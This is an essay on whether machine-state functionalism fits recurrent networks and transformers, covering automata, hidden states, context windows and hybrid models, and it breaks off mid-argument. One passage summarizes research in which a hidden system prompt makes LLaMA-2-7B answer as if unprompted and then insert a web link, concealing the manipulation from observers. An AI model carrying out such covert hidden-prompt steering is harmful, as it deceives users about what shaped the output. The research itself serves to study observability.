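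The gain matters more for exactness than for practice, at least in this example. After about 30 a's, the probability of another a is so close to 0.9 that the two are indistinguishable in 32-bit arithmetic, so a deterministic automaton with about 30 states is an excellent approximation. A model could also avoid the notes by storing the probability of X in its hidden state, but tracking such probabilities exactly takes more bits as the string gets longer. The construction in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) does this with precision that grows in proportion to the string's length.

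Putnam's definition covers both kinds of automaton, so a recurrent language model has a machine table and a Total State in his sense, with or without reasoning text. His further conditions for pain are harder to meet. Earlier text changes a model's later predictions, which is a limited form of learning from experience, and training may give a model something like preferences. But tokens don't normally indicate damage to the hardware, so a model that receives only text lacks the pain sensors that Putnam thought it natural to require. He gave no comparable list of conditions for belief or other mental states.

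### The clause against decomposition

Putnam added clause 3 so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. The clause excludes a recurrent network with several layers only if the layers separately have the kind of Description that the capacity for pain requires. Each layer is an automaton that takes its input from the layers below, but this doesn't show that it has the required kind of Description, since everything has a Description of some kind.

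Whether the clause excludes a system depends on the kind of Description required, as the cascade of two parity automata that counts modulo 4 shows. Suppose, as a stand-in, that the required organization is counting modulo 4. The cascade passes because it has this organization and neither half does, each having only two states. If counting modulo 2 is enough, the cascade still has a Description of the required kind, because counting modulo 4 also keeps track of parity. But each half has one too, because the first flips at every 1 and the second flips at every carry from the first. The clause then excludes the whole cascade.

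A single layer of a language model turns vectors into other vectors, and getting from tokens to next-token probabilities requires the other layers too. A layer by itself is therefore unlikely to have a preference function over the model's outputs, so the clause probably does not exclude a network merely for having layers.

A server that runs one model on many conversations at once is closer to the swarm of bees. Each conversation has its own hidden state, and none affects the others. If the model has the right kind of Description, each conversation has it separately, so the clause rules out the server as a single subject. This assumes that two parts may share the hardware that stores the weights, whereas each bee has its own body.

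Clause 3 also conflicts with the idea that a system's machine table alone determines whether it can feel pain. Two systems can have the same table even if only one is made of parts that qualify by themselves. The clause rules out pain in that system but allows it in the other.

### Which description is the best one?

The four-unit parity network has a bit-pattern automaton with 16 states and a minimal automaton with 2. Each gives a true Description of the network, and the network's Total State depends on which Description is used. Putnam's definitions allow this because they are relative to a Description, but the doctrine that Block and Fodor discuss does not, because it requires a unique best description.

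The minimal automaton is an obvious candidate because it is unique, and Svete and Cotterell note that deterministic probabilistic automata also have a unique minimal form. But choosing it would turn functionalism into behaviourism, because behaviour alone determines it. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose a system implements a large automaton and a smaller one, either of which is enough to produce its behaviour, and the large one implements the smaller. It is plausible that the large one's extra structure has no mental significance. But all automata with the same behaviour implement the same minimal automaton, so any two systems that behave alike would have the same mental states.

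Chalmers describes a machine that carries out a long calculation to find out whether a number is prime, then outputs 0 whatever the result. It behaves the same as a machine that always outputs 0 without calculating anything, and the minimal automaton for both has one state. A functionalist who thinks the calculation matters needs a description finer than the minimal automaton but coarser than the bit-pattern automaton. Such a description would have to group hidden states by how the network organizes them, and the extraction experiments have identified such groups only for small tasks.

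### One state at a time

An automaton is in exactly one state at any moment, while a person can feel cold, hear music and think about lunch all at once. Block and Fodor point out that behaviour often depends on such simultaneous states, but a machine table can represent only states that follow one another. They suggest describing a person as a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate. One large automaton can always reproduce such a set, but they insist that the two cannot both be the best description.

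Hidden states suggest the less drastic change of identifying a mental state with a set of total states. The four-unit parity network records both the parity of the 1s and the last symbol. "Odd" corresponds to the set {Odd-0, Odd-1}, and "the last symbol was 1" corresponds to {Even-1, Odd-1}. When the unit Odd-1 is on, the network's total state belongs to both sets. In a large network, one hidden state could likewise belong to the sets for an English text, an open bracket and a question.

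This means mental states no longer match machine states one to one. A machine with N states has 2^N sets of states, and the table doesn't identify the few that might be mental. The parity network has 16 sets of reachable states, including {Even-0, Odd-1}, which doesn't correspond to anything obvious.

Block and Fodor also object that many mental states do not happen at a particular time. Someone who believes that the sun is far away still believes it while asleep or thinking about something else, and the belief is not an activity. By contrast, a machine can enter and leave every state in its machine table.

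The objection distinguishes two ways a language model stores information. If a user gives her name at the start of a conversation, the hidden state must store it, and a conversation without the name leads to a different hidden state. A fact learned in training, such as the capital of France, is stored in the weights. It affects the transitions and outputs from many hidden states but is not itself a hidden state. Block and Fodor allow that a belief might correspond to some abstract property of the whole machine table, but they think this abandons the claim that mental states are machine states.

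### Unlimited and structured thoughts

A machine table is a finite list, but there seems to be no limit on the thoughts a person could have. Block and Fodor mention the beliefs that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and so on. Nobody lives long enough to have them all, but Block and Fodor attribute this to limits of memory and lifespan, which they think a psychological theory should ignore. Without those limits, no finite list can contain a separate state for each possible belief.

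A finite-precision network falls short in the same way, because it has only finitely many hidden states. The dispute is therefore about which description is best, as it was for LSTMs that count. Such an LSTM is a finite automaton, but describing it as an unlimited counter explains its behaviour better until the count reaches its limit. Block and Fodor want the theory of a mind to resemble the counter description, with memory limits added afterwards.

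They concede that mental states might still be what they call computational states. These include any condition that can be specified in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just passed through 372 states. Even a finite automaton has infinitely many of these. But a recurrent network's later behaviour depends on its history only through the hidden state, so most computational states would make no difference to that behaviour.

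Putnam's account had another source of unlimited variety in the Turing machine's tape. *p on functionalism* (2023) quotes him as recalling in 1988 that his original version defined mental states by the states of a Turing machine together with the contents of its memory, the paper tape. An unlimited tape can have infinitely many different contents. A recurrent network without external tools has no tape besides its hidden state, so its total state already includes its memory contents.

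Thoughts also have structure. Believing that it is cold and wet seems to include believing that it is cold, just as the sentence for the first includes the words for the second. Block and Fodor object that a machine table cannot express this, because no state in it is part of another. Renaming all the states changes nothing that matters about the table. They treat this and the unlimited number of possible thoughts as a single problem. Sentences are both unlimited in number and similar in structure because a fixed set of rules builds them from a fixed vocabulary, and Block and Fodor expect the same of thoughts.

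The numbers in a hidden state can supply some structure. Suppose one number is 1 if the text so far reports cold and 0 otherwise, and another number does the same for rain. The hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1) then share their first entry. A table that labels them S₃ and S₄ does not show that shared entry. However, a network does not have to store its information this neatly, and one number per statement would not produce unlimited combinations.

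### Tables that differ slightly

Two machine states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states with the same probabilities. Block and Fodor object that this condition is too strict, using the example of two people who stub their toes. If one will most probably say "damn" and the other "darn", they are in different machine states, so machine-state functionalism implies that they have different kinds of pain.

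A difference in one state then makes the states that lead to it differ too. For example, suppose a copy of the two-state generator above writes 0 with probability 0.61 and 1 with probability 0.39 when in Odd. The two Odd states differ because their output probabilities differ. The two Even states have the same output probabilities, but they also differ, because each moves to its own automaton's Odd state after a 1. In general, if every state of each automaton can lead to every other state of that automaton, the two automata share either all their states or none.

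Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, normally changes its next-token probabilities in many hidden states. If the best description includes those probabilities, the fine-tuned model has no state in common with the original, even if the only noticeable change is in its use of one word. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 has the same effect if it changes the probabilities anywhere that matters. Even the same weights can give different automata on hardware that adds numbers in a different order.

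Storing each hidden value in 8 bits instead of 16 also reduces the number of possible states. For a hidden state of 100 numbers, the maximum falls from 2^1600 to 2^800, so the automata whose states are bit patterns cannot match state for state. The two versions may still share a coarser description. In the tanh version of the parity network, for example, every hidden value is −1 or 1, which both formats can represent. If the rounded weights still give totals far from 0, the network passes through the same four patterns as before.

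Few people would accept that rounding a model's weights replaces all its mental states, if it has any. Putnam allowed for inexact matches. He expected states such as hunger and thirst to have "more or less similar" transition probabilities in different species, within wide and ill-defined limits, and hoped that psychology would find a standard form for describing such states. But similarity is not transitive. Suppose two states count as the same if their probabilities differ by at most 0.001, and each of 500 rounds of fine-tuning raises one probability by 0.001. Every version then has the same states as the one before it, but the last version does not have the same states as the first, because the probability has risen from, say, 0.2 to 0.7.

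The last of Block and Fodor's objections would apply even to systems with identical machine tables. Two systems might be in the same machine state even though pain feels different to each, or one feels nothing. Block and Fodor treat this as a serious difficulty but not a refutation. A functionalist can reply that the laws of nature rule such cases out, or that a difference in feeling without a difference in function does not matter to psychology. The second reply awkwardly implies that something could be in pain while feeling nothing. Theorems about recurrent networks cannot settle the issue, because they concern only transitions and outputs.

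### States with parts

Chalmers proposed the combinatorial-state automaton, whose total state is a vector [S¹, …, Sⁿ]. Each component takes one of finitely many values, called substates, and has its own rule that determines its next value from the current vector and the input. An ordinary finite automaton can simulate any combinatorial-state automaton whose vector is finite, so the vector adds no computing power. It does make implementation more demanding, because the physical system must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the rules specify.

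A hidden state fits this definition with little change. Each of its D numbers is a component with up to 2^k substates. In an Elman network, the rule for each component is one row of the update formula. In a diagonal state-space model, the rule uses only the component's own old value and the layer's input. An upper layer's rules also have the required form, because the new values it receives from the layer below are functions of the old vector and the current token.

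The parity network becomes an automaton with four components, each with two substates. Its rules cover all 16 patterns, including the 12 that no text produces. A device that implements this automaton must therefore respond correctly even after a fault turns on two units at once. A device can implement the two-state minimal automaton without meeting this condition.

Several of Block and Fodor's objections become weaker because a system can be in many substates at once, and two total states can share some of them. A small change also need not alter every update rule. For example, fine-tuning only the matrix that turns the hidden state into probabilities leaves the update rule for each component of the hidden state unchanged. However, fine-tuning all the weights still changes every rule, and a finite-precision vector still has finitely many possible values.

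The choice of components is also unclear. In a layer with a linear update and a full matrix, one can replace h by Qh, for any invertible matrix Q, and adjust the other matrices so that the outputs stay the same in exact arithmetic. Each new component is then a linear combination of the old ones. The squashing function in an Elman network prevents most such changes because it acts on each number separately. A researcher who finds that some combination of units carries information still has to argue that the combination, rather than the individual units, is the relevant component.

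Chalmers requires each component to occupy its own physical region. A graphics processor may copy a hidden unit's value to a new memory location and later reuse the old one for something else. For the similar case of computers with virtual memory, Chalmers suggests either a weaker condition of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the hardware implements a more complicated automaton that stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the intended one.

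### Does a rock implement every automaton?

Machine-state functionalism assumes that there is a fact about which automata a system implements. Putnam came to doubt this, and in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton. If he is right, machine-state functionalism implies that a rock has every mental state a machine table can define.

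Putnam considered a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton without inputs that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as gravity keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label the set of physical states it passes through in the first minute s₁, the set for the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we then define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

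For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs realizes the automaton. If so, functionalism would again amount to behaviourism.

Chalmers replies that a single matching sequence of states is not enough to implement an automaton. If the system were in a state corresponding to A, it would have to move to one corresponding to B, even under somewhat different conditions. The rock does not meet this requirement, because a gust of wind at 12:03 might have put it into a physical state outside s₁ to s₇. The system must also have the right transitions for states that the automaton did not enter on that occasion.

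Chalmers then shows that simple additions meet these requirements for automata without inputs. A clock that reliably runs through a series of states, together with a dial that stays where someone sets it, implements every such automaton. The clock supplies the steps, with a different starting state for each dial setting. He concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

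A clock and a dial are not enough once a system has inputs, because its transitions must also be correct for inputs it could have received but did not. But if the system keeps a complete record of its inputs, we can still meet this requirement by choosing a suitable mapping from records to states. For parity, we can map every record with an even number of 1s to Even and every other record to Odd, which makes the transitions correct whatever input comes next. A device that has a dial, keeps such a record and gives the right outputs therefore implements every finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour. By this standard, the machine that always outputs 0 can implement the prime-testing machine once it has a dial and a record of its inputs.

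Combinatorial-state automata exclude nearly all such cases, because the separate parts must also respond correctly in new combinations. A false implementation could achieve this only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three components, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps. With 100 components, it would grow by a factor of 10^40 in 20 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition still wrongly counts these impossibly large systems as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out the details.

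A computer that runs a recurrent network passes these tests, which the rock fails. If someone writes a different vector into the memory that holds the hidden state, the program computes the next vector from it by the same rule. A recording of one conversation matches the network's states during that conversation, but changing an early token in the recording does not change the later ones. The argument about rocks is therefore a weak reason to deny that a recurrent network has a definite machine table, though the network still has more than one.

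### Why Putnam gave the doctrine up

Shagrir's *The rise and fall of computational functionalism* (2005) calls Putnam the father of computational functionalism and holds him largely responsible for its demise. Putnam had turned against his first version well before 1988. Murphy (2025) quotes the view that Putnam rejected in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life", that a whole human being is a Turing machine and that psychological states are Turing states or disjunctions of them. A disjunction here is a set of total states, such as {Odd-0, Odd-1}.

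One of his reasons was that a total state cannot simply be pain, because it also determines whether the person hears a noise or is about to speak. Another was that a Turing machine stores what it learns on its tape and not in its state, whereas jealousy, for example, depends on what someone has learned and remembers. This second reason has less force against a recurrent network, whose hidden state holds whatever the network retains from the text.

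*Representation and Reality* went further. According to the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by Blackwell's, it concludes that the computational analogy cannot answer the important questions about belief, reasoning, rationality and knowledge. *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism*, a 2003 dissertation, identifies three main arguments in Putnam's work of that period: the argument about rocks, an argument using Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and an argument that a mental state such as a particular belief does not reduce to a particular computational state. The dissertation finds severe problems in all three.

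The third argument extends Putnam's case against identifying mental states with brain states. He argued that an octopus and a human can both be hungry even though their brains differ. But their machine tables may differ just as much, and so may those of two people who reached the same belief by different reasoning. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

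Putnam also came to hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Heil's *Functionalism, realism and levels of being* traces this change of view to Putnam's work from 1975 onwards. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could have the same internal organization as someone on Earth, yet their thoughts about "water" would concern different liquids. Likewise, two networks with the same weights, one trained on texts from each planet, would be in the same hidden state after processing the same sentence about water.

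Dividing the hidden state more finely cannot remove this difference, because the difference lies outside the network. A functionalist can accept this and claim only that the hidden state accounts for the part of a belief internal to the system. Alternatively, a functionalist can count the surroundings as part of the automaton, but then the hidden state is no longer the automaton's total state.

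## What counts as a transformer's state

A recurrent network's hidden state can serve as the state of an automaton because it has three properties. It has a fixed size, the same rule updates it at every step, and it screens off the past, meaning that once the hidden state is known, the earlier text gives no further information about the network's later behaviour. In a transformer, no single candidate for the state has all three properties. The candidates are the tokens it has processed, its key-value cache, and its activations at the current position, which are the vectors its layers compute for the newest token.

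### Tokens, cache and activations

Each attention layer caches a key vector and a value vector for each token. The layer compares a new token's query vector with all the stored keys to get the weights for averaging the values.

Consider a toy transformer with a single attention head that reads 0s and 1s and gives every symbol so far the same weight, so its output is the fraction of 1s. After the string 01, the cache holds the values 0 and 1, and the activations at the current position are the newest symbol, 1, and the average, 1/2. After 0101, the cache holds four values, but the activations are again 1 and 1/2. If another 1 follows, the average becomes 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. The current activations therefore do not determine the next ones, and the head has to read the cache to compute them.

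| Candidate | Fixed size? | Does one rule update it? | Does it screen off the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token history | no, it grows until the window is full | yes: add the new token and, if the window is full, drop the oldest | yes, if the program computes everything from these tokens |
| Key-value cache | no, it grows until the window is full | yes: compute the new token's vectors from the cache and add them | yes |
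| Activations at the current position | yes | no, the next activations also depend on the cache | no, later steps also read the vectors of earlier tokens |

As long as the program has dropped nothing, the tokens and the weights determine every vector in the cache, so the cache contains no information that the tokens lack. Storing these vectors only saves recomputing them, and it takes far more memory than storing the tokens. For example, if a model has 12 layers and each stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each per token, at 16 bits per number, the cache takes up 294,912 bits per token. Fewer than 16 bits are enough to identify one token among 50,000.

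The current activations may contain more information about earlier tokens than the toy example suggests. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token, and that this remains true during training. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of such a proof. The toy head is an exception because its weights are exactly equal by design. In an ordinary transformer with exact numbers, the newest vector would identify the entire prompt.

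The newest vector is still not the transformer's state in a causal sense, because changing the cached vectors of earlier tokens could change later outputs even if the current activations stayed the same. A recurrent network has no such cache. Finite precision also limits which texts the newest vector can distinguish. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits, but identifying a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,610 bits, so some texts must share a vector. With 32 bits per number, the vector would have enough bits to distinguish all of them.

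### A limit on context makes the model finite

If the vocabulary has V tokens and the window holds at most L of them, the number of possible histories is

V⁰ + V¹ + … + V^L,

where V⁰ = 1 stands for the empty history. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, this is about 10^4699, and only about one history in 50,000 is shorter than the full window. The recurrent network with 3,200 bits of hidden state had at most 10^963 states. Both numbers are finite, so a transformer with a limited window is a finite automaton too.

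Once the window is full, the model drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. With a window of three tokens, a model that has read "the cat sat" and writes "down" predicts the next token from "cat sat down". HLRS's *Transformers as Markov processes*, a philosopher's walk-through of the argument, points to the line in Andrej Karpathy's small program nanoGPT that crops the text this way.

A model that samples its tokens is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this holds for the whole window but not for the newest token alone. For example, the probabilities for the word after "sat" depend on whether "cat" or "judge" came before it.

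In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with a window of three on 40 binary digits. Each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. The model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 nonempty histories, so they could write out its whole table of transition probabilities. If an even sum gives 0 and an odd sum gives 1, a sequence that contains 001 repeats the windows 001, 011, 110 and 100 forever, but a model that samples its digits can leave this cycle.

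Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has a single long-run distribution over windows, whatever the prompt, because the model gives every token a positive probability and so can reach any full window from any other in L steps. In the long run, the small model mostly visited windows from its training data. How quickly it reached the long-run distribution depended on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. It took about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

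For a large model, the table is too big to write out. Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3's would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries, while the model's training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens. Many programs never sample the least likely tokens, and the proof about long-run behavior fails for them.

A strict window makes the transformer an automaton whose state depends only on the last L tokens. It cannot reproduce some automata that have only two states. For example, the two-state generator of strings with an even number of 1s may stop in Even but never in Odd. However large L is, after L or more 0s in a row the window contains only 0s in both cases, so the transformer has to give the same probability of stopping in both.

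### Cached vectors that outlast their tokens

How much a transformer forgets depends on how the program drops a token. Suppose the window holds three tokens and the model has read a, b and c when d arrives. One program deletes a and recomputes all vectors from b, c and d. A faster program deletes only the vectors stored for a and keeps those for b and c. But in a model with several layers, the upper-layer vectors for c already include information that a lower layer read from a, so the model can still get information about a through c when it processes d.

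In the faster program, text older than the last L tokens can still affect the next token, but only through the cache. If the model has N layers and each looks back at most L − 1 positions, information can travel N(L − 1) positions through the cached vectors. With 48 layers and a window of 1,000, that is 47,952 tokens. The model is still a Markov chain, but its state is the cache or, equivalently, a much longer stretch of text. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also describes a transformer's state as a window of vectors that loses its oldest member at each step, but it analyzes only the newest token's vector, which is part of that state.

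*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state can grow without limit. Fixing the size of the cache limits this state. The paper's method, TOVA, uses the attention weights to decide which tokens to drop from the cache. On four tasks with long texts, it performed nearly as well as the full model, in some cases with one eighth of the cache.

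Under such a rule, the first token's vectors could stay in the cache forever if they kept receiving enough attention, so there is no fixed distance beyond which a token stops affecting the output. But the cache still has a fixed number of bits. If the position numbers also stay within a fixed range, the bound 2^(kD) applies, with the cache in place of the hidden state.

### Recovering the state from the text

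Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether an observer can work out a transformer's state from the text it produces. They define the state as the window of tokens. Each token the model generates becomes the newest entry in the window, so after t steps the observer knows the last t entries. Once the model has filled the window with its own text, the observer knows all of it. Someone who also sees the prompt knows the window from the start. An observer who also has the weights can then compute every activation. The 2025 conference version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, concludes that only one sequence of states is compatible with the text that a current transformer produces.

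This changes if the provider puts a system prompt, instructions the user does not see, before the text. Liu and colleagues gave two models 100 different one-token hidden prompts and compared the continuations. In the worst cases, about 35% of GPT-2's sequences of internal states and 20% of LLaMA-2-7B's produced identical text, and for GPT-2 this remained true even after 100 tokens. They also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B begin its answer exactly as it would without the prompt, then insert a web link.

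An observer who knows a recurrent network's weights, starting vector and all its tokens can also recover its hidden state by running the network. Recurrent networks and transformers differ when the observer has missed the beginning. Someone who starts watching the two-state generator during a long run of 0s cannot be certain whether it is in Even or Odd, but someone watching a transformer with a strict window knows its state after seeing L tokens, whatever came before.

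### Merging histories and keeping them

A recurrent network merges input histories as it processes them. If 11 and 0110 lead to the same hidden state, the network's later outputs cannot depend on which one it received. A transformer keeps the two histories distinct as long as both fit in its context window. It may still give the same outputs after both, whatever input follows, in which case they belong to the same state of its minimal automaton. Even then, its context holds the original history, and the model recomputes at each step what the two have in common.

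In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) distinguish recurrent networks from transformers by when they select information. A recurrent network filters each input as it arrives, while a transformer often postpones the choice until it needs the information. If a user lists 100 names and then asks for the 37th, a recurrent network must already have stored all 100, because the user could have asked for any of them, whereas a transformer can look up the 37th when asked.

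Postponing is less helpful when the answer depends on a long series of changes. Mozer and colleagues give a dialogue in which Gemini 3 (Fast) was supposed to think of a number from 1 to 100. It replied "lower" to the guess 60 and later "higher" to the guess 70, but no number fits both answers. It could have played correctly without choosing a number by working out from its earlier answers which numbers remained possible, but it would have had to repeat this every turn.

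They trace such failures to the direction in which information flows. Within one pass through the text, activations move only from lower layers to higher ones. When a layer updates the state from one token to the next, the new state must therefore lie in a higher layer than the old one. A model with 48 layers can make at most 48 such updates in a row, and the lower layers cannot use the result. The transformer can avoid this limit by writing the result as a token and reading it back, or by combining many updates in one layer.

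A transformer computes its cached vectors as it reads each token, before the user's question arrives, so "on demand" is only partly right. These vectors can contain summaries of the earlier text, and the transformer chooses among them later.

### How compactly a transformer can describe a language

Keeping the text can make a model much smaller. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that a small transformer can recognize some languages that require an enormous automaton. Their transformers have fixed precision, accept text of any length, and use unique hard attention, which gives all the weight to the one position with the highest score instead of averaging.

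For each n, one can construct a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n and which accepts strings that record every step of a Turing machine as it counts from 0 to the largest number with 2^n binary digits. Each row of the record describes the machine's tape at one moment, and every cell in the row has a short binary address. To check a cell, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier cell with the same address and compares the two. The shortest string the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

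If an automaton accepts any string, the shortest one it accepts has fewer symbols than the automaton has states. On a string with at least as many symbols as states, the automaton visits some state twice, and we can remove the symbols it reads between those visits to get a shorter string it also accepts. An automaton for this language therefore needs more than 2^(2^n) states. For a recurrent network to have that many states, its hidden state must have more than 2^n bits.

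Conversely, every transformer of this kind has an equivalent finite automaton of at most doubly exponential size, even though the transformer's record of the text grows without limit. At fixed precision, a single layer that attends only to earlier positions can receive only finitely many different vectors. An automaton can determine which one the layer will select by storing only which vectors have occurred and the order of their first or last appearances. The number of possible vectors can be exponential in the transformer's size, so the number of sets of these vectors can be doubly exponential.

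These transformers recognize only regular languages, and not all of them, since they cannot recognize parity. Their advantage is in size, and it appears only on extreme examples. At n = 10, a recurrent network needs only slightly more than 1,024 bits, but the shortest accepted string has more than 10^308 symbols, too many for any real context window. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact transformers with ordinary averaging attention can be. They show that checking whether two of their transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take doubly exponential time, whereas the same check for two deterministic automata takes polynomial time.

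### Small automata inside transformers

Some transformers nevertheless learn to simulate small automata. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2 models on the three 60-element groups that Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had used to compare architectures. The model reads a sequence of elements m₁ to m_n, then writes the product up to each element, q₁ to q_n. Each product depends only on the previous product and the next element, so a finite automaton with 60 states can perform the task, and the model's output records the automaton's state at each step.

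The transition table has 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a state and an input, 60 for each next state. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in the last layers each respond to the combinations that lead to one particular next state. They could assign a state to 90% of the neurons they classified in the last layer, and about 15.5% of that layer's neurons matched their state's 60 combinations perfectly. They also compared the sets of neurons activated by pairs of prompts. The average score was 0.991, where 1 means that prompts leading to the same state activate identical sets and prompts leading to different states activate sets that don't overlap.

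The researchers also tested the model by changing results in the written text. Its next answer was still almost always right when they changed any result except the most recent one, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when they changed that one. An automaton would behave this way. In a group, a wrong previous state always leads to a wrong next state, so a perfect automaton would score 0 in the second case.

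The model does not carry out this automaton on inputs of every length. Zhang and colleagues trained on each length separately in the experiment where they say their models learn the task for arbitrary lengths. When they trained one model on sequences of up to 20 elements, its accuracy was 0.99 at length 20, 0.53 at 23 and 0 at 30. An LSTM scored 1.00 at all three lengths. The transformer's transition table may still be correct on longer sequences, because the errors could come from failing to find the right element to read next.

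Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers that give the answer without writing and rereading intermediate results. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. They found that the models used one of two methods, and saw no sign that the models went through the sequence one step at a time.

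The first method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, much like the parallel scan for state-space models. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements a position's vector can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100. The second method first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the right order among the rest by combining pairs in a similar way.

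Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from each layer, and found that this worked for sequences whose length grew roughly exponentially with depth. They also replaced the vectors for the beginning of a sequence with those from another sequence, to see in which layers the model still depends on them. They point out that these patterns are necessary for the two methods but do not prove that a model uses them. Models of both types were accurate up to about the training length, after which their accuracy fell sharply, though those that used the first method tended to do better on longer sequences.

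In these models, an intermediate vector represents the function that a stretch of input defines on the automaton's states (an element of the transition monoid), rather than a single state. For example, the vector at the fourth position might contain the combined effect of the third and fourth rearrangements, whatever the order of the objects was before them. This vector holds information about an earlier token, so if a program deleted the third token's vectors but kept the fourth's, the effect of the third rearrangement would still be stored.

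### Linear attention

A change in the formula for attention turns a transformer layer into a recurrent network. Ordinary attention gives the token at position j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ), where q is the current query and kⱼ is that token's key. Linear attention replaces this with φ(q)·φ(kⱼ), where φ is a fixed function that turns a vector into a list of features. The output is then

Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ),

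where vⱼ is the value at position j. The query is the same in every term, so we can take it out of both sums. What is left does not depend on the query, and the layer can update it token by token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ).

The output is Sₜφ(qₜ) divided by zₜ·φ(qₜ). The matrix S and the vector z, both of fixed size, together form the layer's hidden state. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) introduced this form and reported that it generates sequences thousands of times faster than ordinary attention. *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) calls S a key-value cache of constant size and describes how to convert large trained transformers into recurrent networks by training them further.

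The toy head that averages 0s and 1s is linear attention with φ always equal to 1, so S is the number of 1s so far and z is the number of symbols. The hidden state is (1, 2) after 01 and (2, 4) after 0101, so it distinguishes the two strings even though their averages are equal. But 01 and 10 both give (1, 2), whereas a cache stores them differently. At finite precision, both counts eventually stop increasing, like the counter in an LSTM cell.

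Ordinary attention cannot be split up in this way with exact numbers, because no finite list of features reproduces exp(q·k) for all queries and keys. Linear attention therefore loses some of a transformer's ability to retrieve information from earlier tokens. When there are more tokens than the matrix S can store separately, their values mix in its sums. DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, reduces this problem by erasing what S holds for a key before writing the new value.

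### Hybrids

Some recent public models combine the two kinds of memory. According to Steifer, Qwen3-Next's 48 layers alternate runs of recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers, and its successors use the same type of architecture. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid replaces most of a transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet.

In Steifer's description of these layers, a recurrent head stores a d × d matrix, however long the text is, while an attention head stores a key and a value of d numbers each for every token. With d = 128, the recurrent head stores 16,384 numbers and the attention head 256 per token, so the attention head uses more memory from the 65th token on. After 100,000 tokens, the attention head stores 25.6 million numbers. A hybrid's memory therefore grows with the text, but more slowly than that of a transformer with the same number of layers. If a quarter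 of the hybrid's layers used attention and all heads were alike, its memory would grow a quarter as fast.

Steifer illustrates the combination with a small task in which the model reads n bits and then a position j, and has to determine whether the j-th bit differs from the parity of the whole string. For 1011 and j = 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is yes. A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can solve this without writing intermediate text. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and the attention layers look up the bit. The length of the vectors has to grow in proportion to log n.

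A purely recurrent model reads the string before it reads j, so its hidden state must hold enough information to answer a question about any of the n positions. At most two strings give the same answers to all n questions, so the state must distinguish at least 2^(n−1) cases, which takes at least n − 1 bits. An attention-only model of fixed depth and constant precision can find the bit at position j, but to compute the parity it has to write intermediate text whose length grows as a power of n.

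A hybrid model's state consists of the cache of its attention layers and the matrices of its recurrent layers. Even if a program deletes old tokens and their cached vectors, the matrices can retain information from them for as long as the model runs. Earlier tokens can therefore still affect its output, and the tokens in the window generally do not determine its state. If the cache has a size limit and every stored number has a fixed number of bits, a hybrid is again a finite automaton.

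## Does the doctrine fit recurrent models more literally?

A finite-precision recurrent network has a hidden state of fixed size, while a transformer works from a record that grows with the text. This difference suggests an argument that machine-state functionalism fits recurrent language models better:

1. To be in a mental state is to be in a certain state of a machine table that one realizes.
2. A recurrent model with finite precision realizes a fixed, finite machine table.
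3. A transformer whose context grows with the text realizes no such table.
4. Machine-state functionalism therefore applies literally to recurrent models, but to transformers only by idealization.

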